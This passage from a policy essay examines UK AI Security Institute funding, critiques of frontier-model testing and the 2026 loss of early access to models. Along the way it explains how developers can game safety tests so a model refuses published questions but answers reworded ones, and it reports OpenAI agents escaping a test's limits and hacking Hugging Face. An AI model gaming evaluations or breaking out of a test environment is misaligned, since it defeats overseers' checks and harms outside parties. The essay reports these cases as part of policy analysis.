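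Transformer's commentary also provides some evidence for the critics, because it welcomed the split. It argued that combining ethics with safety had made progress on catastrophic risks harder, since Republicans would reject a whole package if they disliked one part. It called bias very important but politically hopeless for now. At least one commentator on the safety side was therefore content for AISI to drop bias for the sake of its other work. The interests of the two causes did conflict here, but over political support rather than money.

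Ministers did not say what the work on bias had cost or where its budget went, so nobody outside government can calculate how much funding was lost. They did announce a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. AISI therefore expanded its work on criminal misuse, which is also a present harm, while giving up its work on bias.

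### The October 2026 package

When ministers gave AISI a further £120 million in October 2026, they also set aside £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. The two figures can't be compared directly because HM Treasury gave no period for the £120 million. Spread over the four years of AISI's existing settlement, it would come to £30 million a year, three times the funding for research on jobs. With the £60 million a year that AISI already receives, the total would be £90 million a year, or nine times that funding.

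| Money for AISI or its predecessor | Money for comparison | Ratio | How far the periods match |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million, announced 2023 | £10 million for regulators' AI skills, 2024 | 10 to 1 | AISI also had a promise of yearly funding |
| £60 million, planned for 2026–27 | £17.1 million, the EHRC's whole annual budget | 3.5 to 1 | Both annual |
| £240 million over four years | £465,000, Fairness Innovation Challenge | about 500 to 1 | Four years against a single competition |
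| £120 million extra, October 2026 | £10 million a year for research on jobs | 12 to 1 or 3 to 1 | Depends on whether the £120 million covers one year or four |

The research on jobs is also an imperfect example of spending on present harms. The Treasury wants to know how AI will change work and how Britain should prepare, which is largely forecasting. The research would not necessarily help someone already dismissed by an algorithm, or the workers who label data for AI companies.

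Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, put the package at more than £600 million. Security took £415 million of this, divided among AISI, biosecurity and two cyber-defence programmes. None of these four items deals with discrimination, but they show that the government was willing to spend heavily on AI risks that a hostile state, a criminal or a pathogen might cause. Critics who want money for work on bias are competing with all of this security spending, of which AISI receives less than a third.

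Spending figures also understate the government's work on present harms because passing a law costs the Treasury little. In the same speech in which he praised AISI, Narayan took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and for announcing a ban on social media for children under 16. But the EHRC's experience suggests that such laws achieve little without money to enforce them.

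### Larger budgets and other funders

Defenders of safety research can point to much larger sums elsewhere. The government allocated £2 billion to AI for the four years from 2026–27, according to Highways Magazine, and AISI's £240 million for the same period equals 12% of that. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported a pledge of up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. In a later plan for AI hardware, the government set aside £400 million for advanced chips, including £150 million for purchases in the summer of 2026. That £150 million would cover the EHRC's shortfall for 16 years.

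Work on present harms receives even less money than safety research, and this reply does not excuse such low spending. But a minister who wanted another £9 million a year for the EHRC could find it more easily in the budget for chips than in AISI's, without cutting one kind of public protection to fund another.

Private funding has also changed since Gebru wrote her essay. In November 2023 the White House announced that ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, had pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, with workers' rights and accountability among their priorities. In October 2025 ten foundations, including several from the first group, launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, somewhat more than the roughly $80 million a year in AISI's original settlement.

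The two pledges may overlap, so their sum may overstate the total. Humanity AI also covers education, culture and security, and most of the money is American. Still, large donors gave more to these subjects after the alarm about catastrophe began, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the alarm had dried up their funding. Philanthropy has limits, though. A foundation can pay researchers to study the British benefits system, but it cannot order the Department for Work and Pensions to publish the redacted parts of its analysis.

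AISI has continued some work on harms to ordinary users. Its researchers led a study, published in Science in December 2025, of how well chatbots change people's political views. The study tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the same month, AISI published a survey in which a third of British adults said they had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. The safety budget paid for both projects, and neither required anyone to believe in superintelligence. But both concern people who choose to talk to a chatbot, whereas Birtwistle worried about people whom institutions judge using software, often without their knowledge.

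## Whether testing frontier models is the right safety work, and who controls it

Michael Birtwistle, who criticised ministers in February 2025 for excluding bias, had already argued in May 2024 that AISI's safety work was too narrow. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), he and two colleagues wrote that AISI tested models such as GPT-4, whereas the public uses products built from those models, and that AISI had no legal power to act on what it found. That July, the institute published a longer study, *Under the radar?* (2024), based on a review of research and interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society.

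### What a test of the model can miss

Developers can game a test. If the questions are public, a company can train its model on them. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to seeing the exam paper before the exam. For example, if a tester relies on 500 published questions about dangerous pathogens, a developer could train the model to refuse all 500. The model would pass while still answering the same questions when they are reworded. Companies can also choose the tests on which their models do well.

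AISI keeps some details of its testing methods confidential to prevent gaming, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, and *Under the radar?* suggested that regulators do the same. But outside scientists cannot check methods that are kept secret.

The model that AISI tests may also differ from the one people use. Results for the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI first offered might be of little use in judging a later version with different safety features. Many customers also fine-tune models, training them further on a small, specialised set of data, and this can override safeguards that worked when AISI tested the original model.

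Birtwistle and his colleagues thought the most fundamental problem was that a model's safety depends on the setting in which it is used. A drug regulator knows roughly who will take a medicine and why, so it can weigh the benefits against the harms, but nobody knows who will use a foundation model or for what. One company might use GPT-4 to draft marketing emails, while a government department uses it to summarise benefit claims for officials who have two minutes per case. Whether the summaries are safe depends on how often the officials check them and what happens to claimants when they don't, which no test of GPT-4 alone can measure. *Safety first?* suggested that AISI study Red Box, an AI tool the government was trying out, including its effects on the people operating it.

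Better tests could reduce the first two problems, and *Under the radar?* expressed confidence that effort would overcome many of the current difficulties. The third problem would remain even if AISI's tests were perfect, because it concerns people and institutions outside the model.

### A larger programme with legal powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted to keep AISI but have it work with regulators in sectors such as health and finance to test AI products in use. New laws would require companies to give AISI and those regulators access to models, training data and documentation, including information on labour practices in the supply chain. Such a rule could have revealed the pay of OpenAI's Kenyan contractors without the need for a journalist's reporting. AISI and the regulators would also be able to block a release or take an unsafe product off the market. The institute gave the example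 of voice-cloning software, which criminals were already using for fraud.

The best-known British critics of AISI's methods warned that their proposals would be expensive. Established safety regulation typically costs more than £100 million a year, and regulating AI might cost more because of the skills and computing power involved. Even £100 million is two-thirds more than AISI's planned budget for 2026–27. Companies might pay part of it through fees or levies, as drug makers and banks do. These critics were therefore asking for a larger public programme with a different aim, and it is a misreading to cite them as opponents of safety spending.

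Under their proposal, a regulator might block the wrong releases if tests cannot establish whether a model is safe. *Under the radar?* itself ranked three uses of model tests from most to least workable at the time: exploring risks, investigating a particular company, and deciding whether a model could go on sale. *Safety first?* argued that regulators need the power to refuse approval before good tests exist, because that power is what lets regulators in other industries set standards for evidence. This is plausible, since drug companies would be unlikely to run expensive trials if nobody required them. But regulators would still have to make their early decisions on weak evidence.

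The government partly agrees with this criticism. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, while AISI builds the evidence about risks. This arrangement would meet the objection about settings if the regulators could do their share, but the equality regulator's frozen budget suggests that at least one cannot. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute as calling the government's approach to AI "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

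### The statement from inside the Bletchley summit

Many of these demands date from the summit where ministers launched AISI. On 1 November 2023, some of the civil society participants issued the *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), in which they acknowledged that they were "a limited few". Most of the campaigners who had written to Sunak beforehand had not been invited.

The signatories set three priorities for any institute that might come out of the summit. It should study AI where people use it, and be willing to ask whether a task needs AI at all. Its research should be independent of industry, with regulators and researchers setting the terms of access to companies' systems. Governments should make transparency and testing compulsory without waiting for more research, because the signatories considered the existing evidence of harm sufficient.

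Critics questioned the independence of the testing, using Ian Hogarth's image of companies marking their own homework. AISI took over some of the testing, but the companies still decided whether to submit their models.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, signed the statement alongside the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. It could sign because the statement did not dismiss the dangers of frontier models. The signatories argued that laws and institutions built for present harms were the "critical groundwork" for dealing with later ones. This is convincing for liability and inspection but less so for biological weapons, since an inspector would learn little about viruses from years of enforcing equality law.

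### Gebru and Torres against general AI

Timnit Gebru's objection would still apply after all of these reforms. In "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal First Monday in 2024, she and the philosopher Émile Torres argued against trying to build AGI at all. One of their reasons is that engineers test a product against a specification, such as the weight a lift must carry. They argue that AGI has no defined purpose or limits, so nobody can write its specification, and no set of tests could show that it was safe.

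Gebru and Torres then asked why so many companies pursue AGI when it is so poorly defined. They blamed a group of overlapping movements whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, these movements hope that technology will transform humanity, or they give great weight to people who might live in the far future. Gebru and Torres traced the movements' ideas to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and argued that its prejudices about race, class and disability persist among those building AGI. They also argued that talk of safety helps companies gather power and avoid responsibility. They urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks, with safety procedures suited to those tasks.

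The history matters more for deciding who should run a programme, because people who share assumptions may overlook the same harms. It cannot settle whether governments should fund the research. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen does not depend on where the concern came from, and Hogarth's case to the Lords relied on national security and the state's lack of expertise, with no appeal to the far future.

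The engineering argument is stronger, and close to the Ada Lovelace Institute's point about settings, but the two lead to different policies. Birtwistle and his colleagues would add tests of products in use, whereas Gebru and Torres would not build systems that nobody can specify. Companies have already built very general models, though, and ending public tests would leave them in use with less outside scrutiny.

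Some people who fear extinction also want a halt. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Gebru and the campaigners for a ban would both stop companies from trying to build superintelligence, though Gebru does not believe it is coming.

### Dangers that only a model test can find

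Testing can show that a model is dangerous even if it cannot prove that the model is safe. All Tech Is Human notes that AISI does not set out to certify any system as safe. AISI reported in December 2025 that leading models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*.

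Tests in ordinary settings would probably have missed this, because a hospital or a recruitment firm has no reason to ask its software for help with a virus, and somebody planning an attack would hide it from regulators. Testers themselves have to ask the model to do the dangerous thing, under controlled conditions and preferably before anyone else can, so the objection about settings has little force for this kind of danger.

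Early tests have also found faults that companies could repair. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credited AISI's tests before release with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities, though their figure does not show how many were serious or how many the companies fixed. They admire AISI but want it to rely less on early access and to help build a British industry of independent AI testers. The experts interviewed for *Under the radar?* had warned that test results might not change what companies do or release.

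Another reply is that critics view safety research too narrowly. Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed the academic literature in "AI safety for everyone" (2025) and found a large body of work on practical problems with current systems. This included work on adversarial robustness (keeping a system reliable when someone feeds it misleading inputs) and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs). Such work can help with a faulty medical tool as well as a dangerous frontier model.

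This answers critics who regard the whole field as speculation about extinction, but a review of academic papers cannot show how AISI divides its money. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also warned safety advocates that treating safety as a synonym for preventing extinction could exclude researchers who work on other failures and turn people who doubt forecasts of extinction against safety measures in general.

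### Regulatory capture

Gebru told Democracy Now! in October 2026 that technology executives wanted to police themselves, which she called regulatory capture. Two days earlier, President Trump and executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, as Goodman (2026) reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. The standards are good evidence for her view because they are voluntary and were signed by the people they are supposed to restrain.

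Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan in September about Matt Clifford, the former adviser who had helped organise the Bletchley summit. Clifford chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. He had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain ARIA's chair. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how ministers would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company.

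The letter does not allege that Anthropic gained anything. But capture can happen without corruption, because an official who may one day work for a company, or who needs its cooperation, has a reason to be lenient with it. AISI's staff need that cooperation whenever they write about a model whose successor they hope to test. They have still published unwelcome findings, including their December 2026 report that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

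The charge does not fit many safety campaigners well, because they are asking for binding law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, joined others in a letter asking the US Senate for mandatory standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). The signatories also asked Congress not to override stronger state laws. They included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, both concerned with extinction, as well as Consumer Reports and the campaign group Common Cause. In Britain, ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, has proposed turning AISI into an independent regulator with enforcement powers.

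These groups would be unlikely allies for the companies if fear of catastrophe were only a ploy for self-regulation. Gebru could reply that executives can exploit the fear regardless of what campaigners intend, and that large companies can afford regulation that would ruin a small competitor. Both are possible, so there is reason to look at who drafts the rules. But they don't justify abandoning independent testing, which is one of the few ways to check executives' claims about their products.

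### How AISI lost access in autumn 2026

By May 2024, according to *Safety first?*, three of the four leading developers had failed to give AISI early access to their latest models. The arrangement broke down more openly in 2026. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. According to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an official said that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies".

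Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, and The Straits Times carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between the two news reports, so AISI probably waited longer for Anthropic's models.

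In the same announcement, Narayan told companies that could not adequately control a system's risks, "do not release the system". A medicines regulator would not have to ask, because it can refuse to approve a drug.

The interruption supports the critics' complaint that AISI can work only with permission. It supports their remedy less clearly, because the request came from a foreign government. The Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed making access a condition of operating in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. But Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so there was no British release to block. Ministers could have threatened Anthropic's sales of other models, but the company would have had to defy either the British or the US government, and it would probably have defied the British.

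Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a related argument in December. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the BBC a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models. The worry is reasonable after September, but by raising it Reynolds effectively admitted that Britain's programme depends on decisions made elsewhere.

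Other parts of the government had been seeking legal powers. According to Smith's (2026) commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, ministers tabled a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) wrote that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

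MPs were less hesitant. After OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, Onwurah asked in her letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, concluded that these commitments guaranteed neither access to new models nor the disclosure of incidents. The committee listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including inadequate redress for people harmed and the lack of powers to demand access or halt a deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for the same powers two and a half years earlier. The committee saw the need for them largely because it feared losing control of AI agents, a concern that many AI ethics scholars consider a distraction.

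Reynolds's objection applies mainly to early access, which Britain cannot obtain if Washington refuses. Parliament could still require companies to report incidents that affect people in Britain, let regulators inspect products already on sale here, and give those harmed a way to claim redress. These measures don't require seeing a model before release, and they would do more for someone wrongly refused benefits than another week of early testing.
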